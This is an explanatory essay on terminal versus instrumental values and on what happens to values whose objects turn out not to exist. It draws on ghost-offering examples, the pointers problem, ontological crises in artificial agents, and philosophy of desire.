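# Values about things that do not exist and values that rest on false beliefs

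## What it means to value something that does not exist

People care about many things they know only through their beliefs about the world, such as the welfare of strangers or the peace of the dead. Sometimes such a belief is false, and the person then values something that does not exist. This problem comes up in old philosophical disputes over the soul and free will, and researchers who design artificial agents have studied a mathematical version of it since at least 2011.

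Two imaginary people, Lien and Bao, both leave rice and incense at a family shrine. Lien believes that her ancestors' ghosts made her child sick and that offerings will persuade them to lift the illness. Bao believes that his ancestors' ghosts can be happy or miserable, and he wants them to be happy whether or not he gets anything in return.

Then both learn that there are no ghosts. Lien still wants her child to recover, and she can now spend the money on a doctor instead. She cared about the ghosts' mood only because of the child, so she can stop caring about it without giving up anything she wanted. Bao loses the thing he wanted, and he had no further goal behind the offerings that he could now pursue in a better way.

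A value is *instrumental* when a person values something only because they believe it will bring about something else they value. It is *terminal* when they value the thing for its own sake. Lien's concern for the ghosts is instrumental and Bao's is terminal. A value is *belief-dependent* if its holder would drop it on learning that a particular factual belief is false. Lien's concern is clearly belief-dependent. Bao's is harder to place, because if he learned that there were no ghosts, he might stop caring about them, or he might go on wishing there were some to make happy.

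### What a value is about

Lien and Bao each have a *world model*, or ontology, which is a picture of which things exist and how they behave. Theirs include ghosts, whose moods improve with offerings. Researchers represent preferences mathematically with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent prefers it. Bao's would give higher numbers to states in which the ghosts are happier. No real person has preferences this orderly, but the idealisation lets researchers ask exactly what a value takes as its input.

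Bao has never observed a ghost's happiness, but he has observed good harvests and untroubled dreams, which he explains by supposing that the ghosts are content. The ghosts' happiness is therefore a *latent variable*, a quantity included in a world model to explain observations but never itself observed. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) points out that trees and cars are latent too. We infer a tree from the light that reaches our eyes, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

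The concept "tree" has a *referent*, a thing in the world that the concept picks out. Trees occur in many places, and examining one gives information about others, so an alien with a very different world model could also notice the pattern. "Ghost" probably has no referent. A terminal value has a *missing object* when it is about something that the corrected world model does not contain.

Wentworth's essay is about two convictions that are hard to reconcile. One is that people value the actual state of things, not their own estimate of it. In a later note on the essay, Wentworth traces this idea to the case of someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If a technician leaves the name off, the customer will probably never find out, but they still won't have got what they paid for. A person may also hope that a friend who vanished ten years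 ago is living happily, and never learn whether it is true. Likewise, a deception that left Bao certain the ghosts were happy would not give him what he wants.

The other conviction is that the things people value belong to their world models, which can be wrong about what exists. Let X stand for the latent variables in a person's world model and u for the utility function. The person chooses actions that raise E[u(X)], the average of u(X) weighted by the probabilities the person assigns to the possible values of X, but wants u(X) itself to be high. In the plaque example, a fact determines X whether or not anyone knows it, because the name either is on the plaque or isn't. In the ghost example, nothing in the world determines X, and it is unclear what the person is estimating.

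Wentworth concludes that speaking of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, like giving a function in a program the wrong kind of input. This goes too far as a general claim, since Wentworth accepts in the same essay that some latent variables, such as trees, correspond to structures in the world. The claim fits values about ghosts much better. Wentworth uses the term *pointers problem* for the general task of finding which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and of saying what "correspond" means.

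Wentworth had artificial intelligence in mind. A machine built to help Bao could adopt his world model and make bad predictions, or keep a better one in which his wishes have no clear meaning. A well-informed friend who wanted to help him would face the same choice.

An obvious reply to the ghost example is that it poses no problem, because if there are no ghosts then no ghost is unhappy, and Bao can relax. Abram Demski (2021) changes the example to answer this reply in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. In Demski's version, almost everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and appeals to them to justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives. A member who learns that there are no ghosts does not know how to go on, and does not trust their own first reaction. They might keep the old values and drop only the explanations. They might drop every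 value they used to justify by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might go through the values one at a time, asking which they would have come to hold anyway and which the belief in ghosts had warped.

This shows that the discovery can do real damage, but here other values depend on the ghosts, whereas Bao simply cared about them. A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that many minds work this way, since most of what motivates a person, such as the wish to protect their family, does not depend on ghosts. For Bao's simpler case, the reply is half right. It would satisfy someone who only wanted no ghost to suffer, but Bao wanted happy ghosts to exist, and none do.

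Another commenter on the same essay pointed out that behaviour alone doesn't establish what a person values. People may light incense for the ghosts, because their neighbours do, or because they like the smell, and someone who sincerely says the ghosts are the whole reason may have the other motives too. Watching Lien and Bao at the shrine would not reveal which of them is about to lose something, and telling their values apart would take a different kind of test.

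### When the world model changes

In December 2012, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, described a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, some school-level physics and a rough psychology of people and pets. Its utility function takes those objects and their properties, such as shape and colour, as input. A prankster then replaces the world model with one based on modern particle physics. The coins are still on the floor, but the new model has no entry for coins, so the utility function receives input it cannot process and the program crashes.

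The robot has undergone an *ontological crisis*, which happens when an agent's values are stated in terms that its new world model lacks. The phrase comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent can work out how well it is doing from where the atoms are and how they move. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps do not appear at all, it no longer has an obvious way to score any state of the world.

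To avoid this difficulty, De Blanc considers defining the utility function over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same however much its world model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders want it to change the world, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy for that. Wentworth's point about the plaque is similar. An agent that cared only about its own sensations could keep revising its world model without a crisis, but Bao cares about something beyond his sensations, so he can face one.

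Dai thought that human world models resemble the robot's. People treat themselves, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing, and they think of pain as a label attached to a person, although physics has no such labels. Yet people who study physics continue to function. According to Dai, they keep the everyday model, leave their values defined in terms of it, and use physics for particular calculations. Dai considered this rather clever, but doubted that it would work in a future where minds can be copied or merged. Dai also took seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate human values into physical terms.

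What counts as a crisis in a human being is less clear. The entry for the term on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Goals that came from a religious view of life become obsolete, and the person has to rebuild their preferences. Dai disagreed, arguing that a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from a world of people and matter, since the second is the first with the number of gods set to zero. The entry describes an upheaval in someone's life, which can happen even if every term in their values keeps its meaning. Dai is asking whether the old values can still be expressed in the new model.

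### Absent, made of parts, or impossible

The disagreement over loss of faith is easier to follow if we distinguish three discoveries. A person may learn that a thing does not exist, that it exists but is made of parts, or that nothing could ever have fit the concept.

Ghosts are absent, meaning that the world could have contained them but does not. In *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) contrasted absent things with things made of parts. He was responding to the poet John Keats, who had complained that "cold philosophy" emptied the air of its haunts and the mine of its gnomes, and destroyed the rainbow as well. Yudkowsky replied that the haunts and gnomes are gone but the rainbow is still there. An explanation of why people see rainbows includes the rainbow, whereas an explanation of why a traveller sees a lake in the desert may include only a mirage and no lake.

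Heat, like the rainbow, still exists after physics has explained it. When physicists worked out that the heat of a body is the motion of its particles, people who wanted a warm house could go on wanting one. The robot's coins also exist, but the robot cannot recognise them in a description that mentions only particles.

It can be unclear whether something does not exist or exists as a collection of parts. Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that produces the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. If five symptoms tend to occur together, a model that links every pair needs ten links, while a model that links each symptom to one hidden cause needs only five. The hidden cause is easier to think with, but that alone is no reason to believe it exists. The ten-link model could be taken to show that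 depression does not exist, or to show what depression is. Someone who wants to cure depression is unlikely to lose interest under either interpretation.

Philosophers of mind have run into the same ambiguity. Eliminative materialism is the view that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, its early defenders sometimes claimed that there are no mental states, just brain states, and sometimes that there are mental states, but they are just brain states. W. V. Quine doubted that the difference mattered much. It could matter a great deal to someone whose values concern minds, because on the first wording the thing they care about does not exist, while on the second they have learned what it consists of.

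The standard candidate for an impossible object is uncaused free choice. On some views, a truly free choice must be neither the product of earlier causes nor a matter of chance. The argument against such a choice is that if earlier causes settle it, the chooser could not have done otherwise, and if nothing settles it, the outcome is luck. If this argument is sound, no possible world contains such a choice, whatever its physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to hard determinists such as Holbach, who wrote in 1770, the weaker claim that nothing in human psychology corresponds to the ordinary notion of freedom. That claim by itself would only put freedom in the same category as ghosts. Many other philosophers take freedom to be a capacity to act on one's own reasons, which puts it in the same category as heat. A person who values free choice may therefore not know which of the three discoveries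 they face until they have settled a dispute about what the concept requires.

Wentworth's example, a perpetual motion machine, is not quite impossible in this sense. The laws of physics appear to rule it out, but one can describe without contradiction what it would do.

These differences affect whether the person still has something to compare other things with. Someone who values warmth needs only a better description of what they already have. Bao has no ghosts, but he can say what the world would have to contain for his wish to come true and compare other things with that. If the object of a value is impossible, there may be no coherent description of it to use for comparison.

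### Two questions

The examples of Lien and Bao raise two questions. The first is which values survive the correction of a false belief. Lien's concern for the ghosts should lapse and her concern for the child should not, but most people's reasons are more mixed than hers, as the example of the incense suggests. The second question comes up only when the object of a terminal value turns out not to exist, and it is what makes a new object the right one. The person can give up the value or look for a *replacement*, something in the corrected world model that might take over the missing object's role. Yudkowsky has called this kind of repair a "rescue".

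*The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who is wondering whether to eat meat and asks a modern acquaintance whether animals have souls. The acquaintance could explain that souls are not really what the altruist cares about, but would probably lose the listener. Or the acquaintance could answer "yes" or "no" based on what the altruist was trying to find out. A simple "yes" replaces the soul, without saying so, with something else, perhaps the capacity to suffer. This seems sensible, since the altruist's concern for animals was real even if souls are not. But a commenter on the essay argued that the modern terms are about as confused as the old one. When asked what suffering is, people mention the felt quality of experience, and when asked what that is, they have little to say. If the commenter is right, the replacement may turn out not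 to exist either.

Bao could care for the living elders of his family, keep his ancestors' memory, or try to carry out the wishes they had while they were alive. Each option preserves some of what he had at the shrine, but none would make his ancestors' ghosts happy.

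## Telling the two kinds of value apart

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that a desire cannot be true or false, because it does not represent anything. A belief about the weather can fail to match the weather, but Hume thought a person's anger no more refers to something else than their thirst or height does. A desire can therefore be unreasonable only when a false belief comes with it, and even then, Hume wrote, the belief is unreasonable rather than the desire. He thought this could happen in only two ways. A person may hope for, fear or grieve over something that does not exist, or they may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that won't bring about what they want.

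Lien is wrong about causes, since she thinks offerings will cure her child, while Bao is wrong about what exists. Hume expected people to respond to either kind of correction by dropping the desire without a struggle. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it once you convince them it isn't. Someone who wants to do something only for its effects will become indifferent to it once they learn it doesn't have them.

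Both of these examples fit Lien better than Bao. The fruit exists, and the person was wrong only about its taste. They still like delicious things and can look for another fruit. Hume gives no example of someone who wants a thing for its own sake and then learns it does not exist. His claim is plausible for fear, because someone afraid of a burglar downstairs will usually calm down on finding the house empty. Wanting is different, because people often want things they know do not exist, such as a cure for an incurable disease.

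Bernard Williams draws a similar distinction in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one. If he does drink it, he acts rationally given what he believes, and his belief explains what he did.

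On Williams's account, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of their motives, which include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as ordinary desires. A false belief can defeat such a reason by producing the motive, or by misleading the person about what would serve a motive that doesn't rest on the mistake. The man with the bottle illustrates both. He wants to drink what is in it only because he mistakenly believes it is gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that mistake, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy it. Finlay argues that philosophers have misunderstood Williams's argument for the wider claim that all reasons depend on a person's motives, but one can accept the point about false belief without settling that dispute.

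Lien's wish to please the ghosts is like the wish to drink what is in the bottle, and her wish for her child's recovery is like the wish for gin. Bao's case is harder. He has no reason to keep making offerings, since they can't make any ghost happy, but his wish for happy ghosts may not have depended on believing in them. He may be more like a man who wants gin and learns that nobody has ever made any.

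### Putting numbers on an offering

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) uses a simple model of decision-making to separate means from ends. Someone is deciding whether to give penicillin to their sister, who has pneumonia. They assign a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and they think she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an act *a* is

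EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the person does *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the penicillin is worth 0.6 to this person.

The person's terminal values are all in U, which has an entry for the sister's life but none for penicillin. Penicillin gets its value from the probabilities. If the person came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, they would want to keep it away from her, but U would not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility theory in the same terms, with non-instrumental preferences among outcomes and instrumental preferences among acts.

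A person may decline to pursue a terminal value when doing so would have terrible consequences. Yudkowsky writes that if saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while and not give her the penicillin. He can still value her life for its own sake. In the model, her survival followed by the end of the world is a different outcome from her survival alone, and has a much lower utility.

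The same arithmetic applies to the shrine. Suppose Bao now has a sick child too, but doesn't think that ghosts have any influence over illness. Lien thinks that an offering raises her child's chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.8, and recovery is worth 10 to her. Bao is sure that an offering will make the ghosts content and that they will be discontented without one, and their contentment is worth 3 to him. The value each of them places on an offering is the expected utility of making it minus the expected utility of not making it:

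Lien: (0.8 × 10) − (0.5 × 10) = 3

Bao: (1 × 3) − (0 × 3) = 3

When they learn that there are no ghosts, Lien concludes that her child's chance is 0.5 with or without an offering, and Bao concludes that an offering can't make any ghost content. The offering is now worth 0 to both. A neighbour would have seen two people put the same effort into offering rice and incense, then stop on the same day.

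The neighbour could have told the two kinds of value apart by offering Lien and Bao a medicine while they still believed in ghosts. This test draws on a point in the philosopher Richard Chappell's essay *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), that someone who wants a thing merely as a means could just as well have any equivalent means instead. Suppose the medicine gives a child a 0.95 chance of recovery, whatever anyone does at the shrine. Both parents will use it. An offering now adds nothing to the chance of recovery, so it is worth nothing to Lien, but Bao values it as much as before.

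| | Value of an offering to Lien | Value of an offering to Bao |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in ghosts, has no medicine | 3 | 3 |
| Believes in ghosts, has the medicine | 0 | 3 |
| Knows there are no ghosts | 0 | 0 |

The medicine has to make the offering useless for recovery, not just less important. If the medicine raised the chance of recovery to 0.7 and an offering could still raise it to 0.8, Lien would have a reason worth 1 to keep visiting the shrine, and the neighbour might mistake her for someone like Bao. The timing also matters, because once both parents have stopped believing in ghosts, the neighbour can only ask what they would have done.

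Many people have both kinds of reason at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. Someone at the shrine might value an offering at 2 for the sake of their child and at 1 for the sake of the ghosts. The medicine would reduce the total from 3 to 1, so in principle the test can measure how much of the value comes from each reason.

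This test can't prove that a value is terminal. If Bao keeps leaving rice and incense after his child has had the medicine, the neighbour knows that he isn't doing it to cure the child. But the neighbour needs a different substitute to test each of the other motives for burning incense. To check whether Bao does it for the smell, for example, the neighbour could burn the same incense in Bao's kitchen. Yudkowsky recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y" for this purpose, but warns that badly chosen dilemmas can mislead. He also thinks that people probably don't store a full history of how they acquired their values, so asking them directly may not help much.

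### Values that depend on a fact

A value can pass every test of this kind and still lapse when its holder corrects a belief. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss an admirer who treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and who would not treasure an identical dress from the same shop. They accept that the wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how the admirer came to treasure the dress, but they deny that the admirer treats it as a means to that feeling. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human being has touched it. People could value such a place even if they could never go there.

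Now suppose the auction house made a mistake, and Diana never owned the dress. The admirer will probably stop treasuring it. By the definitions used here, the value was belief-dependent, but it was also terminal, because the admirer cared about the dress for its own sake. So someone who drops a value after a correction may still have held it as more than a means.

Such a value can depend on an object's usefulness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who suggested that people may choose a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only given that it is useful. A cook who loves such a pan would not swap it for a plain one that fries equally well, but might lose interest in it on learning that the enamel was poisonous and the pan could not be used for cooking.

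Some philosophers hold that only facts or states of affairs can be valuable for their own sake. On their view, the admirer values the state in which a dress that belonged to Diana exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this state has value only because the dress does. They add that someone can treasure the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. The disagreement affects how we should describe the auction house's mistake. If the admirer values the dress, the object of that value exists but lacks the feature it was valued for, whereas if the object is the state, it does not exist, just as Bao's ghosts do not.

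Chappell's essay distinguishes several ways in which a desire for a thing itself can be tied to a belief. Suppose someone wants to eat an exotic fruit and expects it to taste good. They may want both to eat the fruit and to have it taste good, so if it is bland, they have not got what they wanted. They may want to eat it on condition that it tastes good, so if it is bland, the desire no longer applies and they have neither succeeded nor failed. Or they may want to eat the fruit whatever it tastes like, but a disappointing taste would make them stop wanting it. In that case, they still got what they wanted when they ate it.

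A substitution test can't distinguish these cases, because no other fruit would do in any of them. They differ in what the correction means to the person. Bao, who wanted happy ghosts to exist, has not got what he wanted, but someone who wanted ghosts to be happy only if there were any has nothing to regret. A wish that depends on a belief only psychologically may fade after the correction, even though nothing in the wish required it to.

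It isn't always easy to say which description is right. One of Chappell's readers imagined someone who is eager to eat a peach because they expect to find no more for months. They eat it, then learn a few days later that the shops are full of peaches. Chappell thinks the person obviously got what they wanted, so the belief only caused the desire. The reader thought the person got the peach but not what they had wanted it for.

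### Doing one thing as a way of doing another

The division into means and ends also leaves out things that people want because they are instances of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who is woken by a drunk in the street and wants to resist the urge to yell. If they fear that the drunk will throw rocks at the window, keeping quiet is a means of protecting it. But they may also want to be a civil and tolerant person, and on this occasion keeping quiet is what being civil and tolerant consists of, rather than a cause of it. The encyclopedia calls this kind of desire a *realizer desire*, and philosophers including Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have discussed it.

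A third visitor to the shrine, Mai, wants to be a dutiful descendant and believes that this includes feeding the dead. She isn't trying to cure anyone, so the neighbour's medicine would make no difference to her. She would leave the same rice the next morning, and so would look like Bao. But she has no separate concern for how the ghosts feel, and might be equally willing to tend the graves.

When Mai learns that there are no ghosts, she learns that leaving rice at the shrine doesn't feed anyone. She still wants to be a dutiful descendant, and she can act on that by looking after the living or keeping her family's records. Lien also has something left to pursue, but she needs to find out what causes recovery, which is a question for doctors. Mai needs to work out what duty to one's ancestors amounts to if the dead have no needs, and she could know every fact about the world and still be unsure.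 The neighbour could have identified Mai's motive beforehand by offering her another way of honouring the dead instead of another way of curing the sick.

### Means that become ends

Values can also change from one kind to the other. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport described a man who went to sea to earn a living and later became a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the wages, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Similarly, a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for a motive that grows out of an earlier one and then continues without its support, and he described the link between the two as "historical, not functional".

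Another of Allport's examples involves an expectation that turns out to be false. A young mother has no affection for her baby and looks after it from fear of the neighbours and the law, and perhaps in the hope that the child will support her in old age. Over the years of doing so, she comes to love it. The child grows up to be a disgrace who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him. None of her original reasons still applies, but she loves him and stands by him.

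Allport also collected experimental evidence, though most of it concerns behaviour that could persist from habit without anyone valuing it. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Rats that had learned a long route to food went on using it for a time after learning a short one. A researcher named Olson put an irritant on rats' ears, and a month later the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements, although Olson could find no trace of irritation under a microscope. The sailor and the mother are better examples of a change in what someone values, but Allport offered them as illustrations from ordinary life and did not test them.

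If Allport is right about people, how a value began is poor evidence of what supports it now. Lien may have started making offerings for her child's sake, but after twenty years of talking to her ancestors every morning, she may have come to care about them as Bao does. Her account of why she started would not reveal this change, but the neighbour's medicine would, because she would keep going to the shrine. Dislikes can develop the same way. Chappell mentions someone who comes to hate ice cream because eating it always gives them a painful headache, and who still hates it after learning how to avoid the headache.

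Nothing like this can happen in Yudkowsky's model, where the utility function never includes penicillin. He presents the model as an ideal and says the human mind mixes up the two kinds of value, partly because wanting to give someone penicillin and wanting them to live don't feel like different kinds of wanting.

### Is faith a means?

These distinctions help with an argument about religious belief in the comments on *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggests that many human values began as rough rules for satisfying simpler drives, and that people find such values hard to keep once they understand the world better. One of his examples is faith in God, which is hard to endorse as a value if you no longer believe that God exists.

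Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, disagreed, sorting believers into three groups and arguing that in each case the person's real values survive. Some value having faith for its own sake and will refuse to change their minds whatever the evidence. Some value things that go along with faith, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and will pursue those things directly if they lose their faith. Others value something like an accurate picture of reality, and they believed in God because they honestly thought that God was part of reality.

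Ruthenis then suggested that perhaps surviving such changes is what defines a value. This would protect the claim from counterexamples, but only by making it true by definition. It would mean that Diana's admirer, who treasured the dress for years and put it in a charity bag after the auction house telephoned, had never valued it. The three groups also leave out a believer who loves God, much as Bao cares about his ancestors, rather than loving faith or its benefits. Ruthenis later compared this believer to a child who finds there is no cake at home and still likes cake.

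The reply was that God's role in a believer's values differs from cake's role in a child's. Many believers think that God's will determines what is right and wrong. If no being has that authority, they lose their basis for valuing other things too, whereas the absence of a cake doesn't affect the child's other values. Ruthenis answered that values held because God says to hold them are instrumental, so losing them does not threaten the believer's terminal values.

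Another commenter thought this misdescribed what happens to believers. The commenter argued that a world without God makes no sense to a committed believer, who would not accept their later, unbelieving self as a successor, so it would be more accurate to say that one agent has died and another has taken its place. Ruthenis agreed that losing one's faith can be a violent upheaval, but thought that a person's terminal values guide the rebuilding. Neither offered evidence about actual believers, and studies of people who have left a religion bear on the question more directly.

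Even without such evidence, "instrumental" covers too many cases here. Suppose three believers give money to the poor, and each says it is because God commands it. For the first, giving is an instance of obeying God, as leaving rice is an instance of Mai's duty to her ancestors. If God had commanded tree planting instead, this believer would have done that. The second cares about poor people for their own sake, but thinks they matter only because God made them in his image. Planting trees would be no substitute, but this believer's concern might end if the belief did, as the admirer's did. The third began giving out of obedience and has come to care about the people who receive the money, whatever God thinks of them.

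Only the third giver can expect to keep giving for the same reasons after losing faith. Ruthenis's answer comes closest to being right about the first, although obedience is not an effect of giving. It is wrong about the second, whose concern for the poor was never a means to anything.

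## How a terminal value behaves when its object is missing

Bao cared about his ancestors' ghosts for their own sake, so learning that there are no ghosts doesn't show him a better way to get what he wanted. What happens to his concern depends on how his utility function treats a world without ghosts. The function might return the same number for every such world, or it might return nothing, as when the coin-collecting robot crashed. Or the wish might lapse, as a bet does if the race never takes place.

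### Less of what he likes

The first possibility fits Thane Ruthenis's comparison of a believer who loses faith to a boy who comes home and finds no cake. The boy learns only that the world contains less of what he likes than he thought, and he may decide to bake a cake himself.

Suppose that Bao cares about his family as well as the ghosts, and that his utility function is

U = W + 5G

where W is his family's welfare and G is the ghosts' contentment, which runs from 0 to 1. Measured in units of family welfare, fully contented ghosts are worth 5 to him. If there are no ghosts, G is 0 whatever he does. When he chooses between two acts, *a* and *b*, he compares their utilities:

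U(*a*) − U(*b*) = W(*a*) − W(*b*)

Bao will now choose exactly as if he had never cared about the ghosts. But if he used to think they were fully content, he rates the world 5 points lower than he did before.

Any other fixed number would drop out in the same way. As Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem*, an agent never needs to work out its total utility, only how the total changes with the things its actions influence. But the number does affect how Bao takes the news. Suppose G can go down to −1 for miserable ghosts, and he counts absent ghosts as 0. The news is then a loss if he thought the ghosts were happy, and a relief if he thought they were miserable.

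Bao still has a family to care about, but an agent with only one terminal value would have nothing to guide it if the object of that value didn't exist. A commenter who disagreed with Ruthenis imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that nothing in its universe has experiences or ever could. Ruthenis replied that the universe is worthless to such a robot and saw no problem in that. The reply is consistent, but the robot would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, because every outcome is worth 0 to it.

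*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a machine whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu calls this a *warrantless goal*, and uses the same term for a machine that tries to wipe out disease by killing witches. But the witch-killing machine makes the same kind of mistake as Lien. Once it notices that killing witches doesn't reduce disease, it still has disease to fight, whereas the first machine has no one to find.

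### One chance in a hundred

People who change their minds about ghosts usually keep some doubt. Suppose Bao still thinks there is a 1% chance that ghosts exist. One morning he can either make an offering, which would raise the contentment of any ghosts from 0 to 1, or do a chore that would add 0.04 to his family's welfare. The offering is worth

0.01 × 5 × 1 = 0.05

so he should go to the shrine, although he is 99% sure that nobody is there to notice. The chore becomes the better choice only if his credence in ghosts falls below 0.04 ÷ 5, or 0.8%.

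This calculation assumes that Bao knows what ghosts like. If he thinks the offering has only a 0.7 chance of making any existing ghosts content, it is worth 0.035, and he should do the chore. Someone who has given up nearly all his beliefs about ghosts has little reason to be confident that they enjoy rice. If Bao thought ghosts were equally likely to enjoy or resent the offering, and would do either equally strongly, it would be worth nothing.

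A little doubt about the sister's nonexistence would have a much larger effect on the machine that is looking for her, because it has no family welfare to weigh against the search. Even if it gives her only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it will keep looking, because nothing else it could do has any value to it.

### When there is no number

The idea that a utility function might return nothing resembles one side of an old dispute about language. In 1905 Bertrand Russell proposed that "the king of France is bald" means that there is a king of France, that there is only one, and that he is bald. France has no king, so on this analysis the sentence is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the theory's main attractions was that it could handle phrases such as "the golden mountain", which do not stand for anything.

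P. F. Strawson objected that a person who uses the sentence takes the king's existence for granted without asserting it. If there is no king, the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise. The linguist Elizabeth Coppock (2022) notes that, for Strawson, the sentence implies that there is a king only in a "strange" sense of "imply" that differs from logical entailment.

On Russell's theory, if there are no ghosts, Bao's sentence "my ancestors' ghosts are content" is false, and so is "my ancestors' ghosts are miserable", because both include the claim that the ghosts exist. If Bao's utility function adds 5 when the ghosts are content and subtracts 5 when they are miserable, a world without ghosts gets 0. On Strawson's theory, neither sentence is true or false in that world, so the function assigns it no value.

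The gap would also affect choices that have nothing to do with ghosts. Adding W to an undefined value doesn't give a number, so Bao could not rank a world in which his child is well above one in which the child is ill. He would have had the same problem while he still believed in ghosts if he had any doubt about them, because expected utility is an average over every state he considers possible, and he can't take that average if the utility of one state is undefined. Believers with doubts can still choose a doctor, so this can't be how most people's values work.

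Wentworth's point about actions suggests that an agent could avoid most of the problem by working out only the things its actions influence. It would not need to consider the ghosts when choosing a doctor, and would get stuck only at the shrine. This works if the ghosts have a separate term, as in U = W + 5G. It would not work in the community Demski described, where people justify honesty and diligence by appealing to ghosts, because almost any decision could involve the ghosts.

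Demski's own essay on *The Pointers Problem* also distinguishes two cases. If people's beliefs already include how they would respond to learning that there are no ghosts, someone who wants to help them can rely on that response. The harder case is a person who would respond in some way but does not trust the response to be right. Such a person's values produce an answer that the person rejects, which seems to describe a human crisis better than a crashing program does.

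### A wish that no longer applies

The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley hold that a desire relates a person to two propositions, one describing what the person wants and the other stating a condition for the desire to apply. Chappell's *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains their view with the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. The condition is that Santa exists. If he does, the desire is satisfied or frustrated depending on how his Christmas goes. If he doesn't, the desire is *cancelled*, neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley compare this to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails, and to Strawson's view that "The king of France is wise" is neither true nor false when France has no king.

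Chappell suggests distinguishing a cancelled desire from a frustrated one by asking whether lacking the object is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. Someone who wants ice cream later if they still feel like it loses nothing by going without once the craving has passed. But a person who wants sweet tea and finds no sugar has missed out on something, so Chappell counts that desire as frustrated. By this test, Bao's wish is frustrated too.

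McDaniel and Bradley also treated the desire for someone to be happy as conditional on that happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objected that the deaths would outweigh this desire without cancelling it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the sister and the black hole. Bradley agreed in a comment on the essay.

Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, questions whether the examples establish a third category. McDaniel and Bradley had argued for it using cases in which the desire goes away. In one, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite and goes to bed without eating, and it seems wrong to say that his earlier desire was frustrated. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has more than one sense. In one sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted is true. In another, it is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats their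 fill but not when they take a pill that removes their appetite. Tom didn't eat, and his desire ended early. Shaw thinks these facts look puzzling only if we confuse the two senses.

This reply doesn't rule out cancelled desires, and Shaw doesn't claim that it does. But the distinction helps with values that depend on beliefs. In another of Shaw's examples, Tom wants someone to play David Bowie's "Heroes" at Alice's funeral, but drops the wish on learning that Alice hated Bowie. Someone then plays the song by accident. What Tom once wanted has happened, but he no longer wants it. Bao could be in the opposite position. If learning the truth about ghosts made him stop caring about them, his wish would end without his getting what he wanted.

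Shaw also quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about someone who wants to eat an apple but loses their appetite after a punch in the stomach. The punch ends the desire, but it isn't what the person wanted. Similarly, a friend who talked Bao out of caring about ghosts might spare him some distress but wouldn't fulfill his wish.

### Wanting ghosts to be happy and wanting happy ghosts

A person can have a wish about a ghost without wishing for the ghost to exist. Schoubye's *Ghosts, Murderers, and the Semantics of Descriptions* (2013) discusses the sentence "Hans wants the ghost in his attic to be quiet tonight". If we apply Russell's analysis within the wish, the sentence means that Hans wants there to be exactly one ghost in his attic and for it to be quiet. But Hans may well prefer to have no ghost. If we instead move the claim of existence outside the wish, the sentence is true only if there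 is a ghost. But a speaker who doesn't believe in ghosts can use the sentence to describe Hans correctly.

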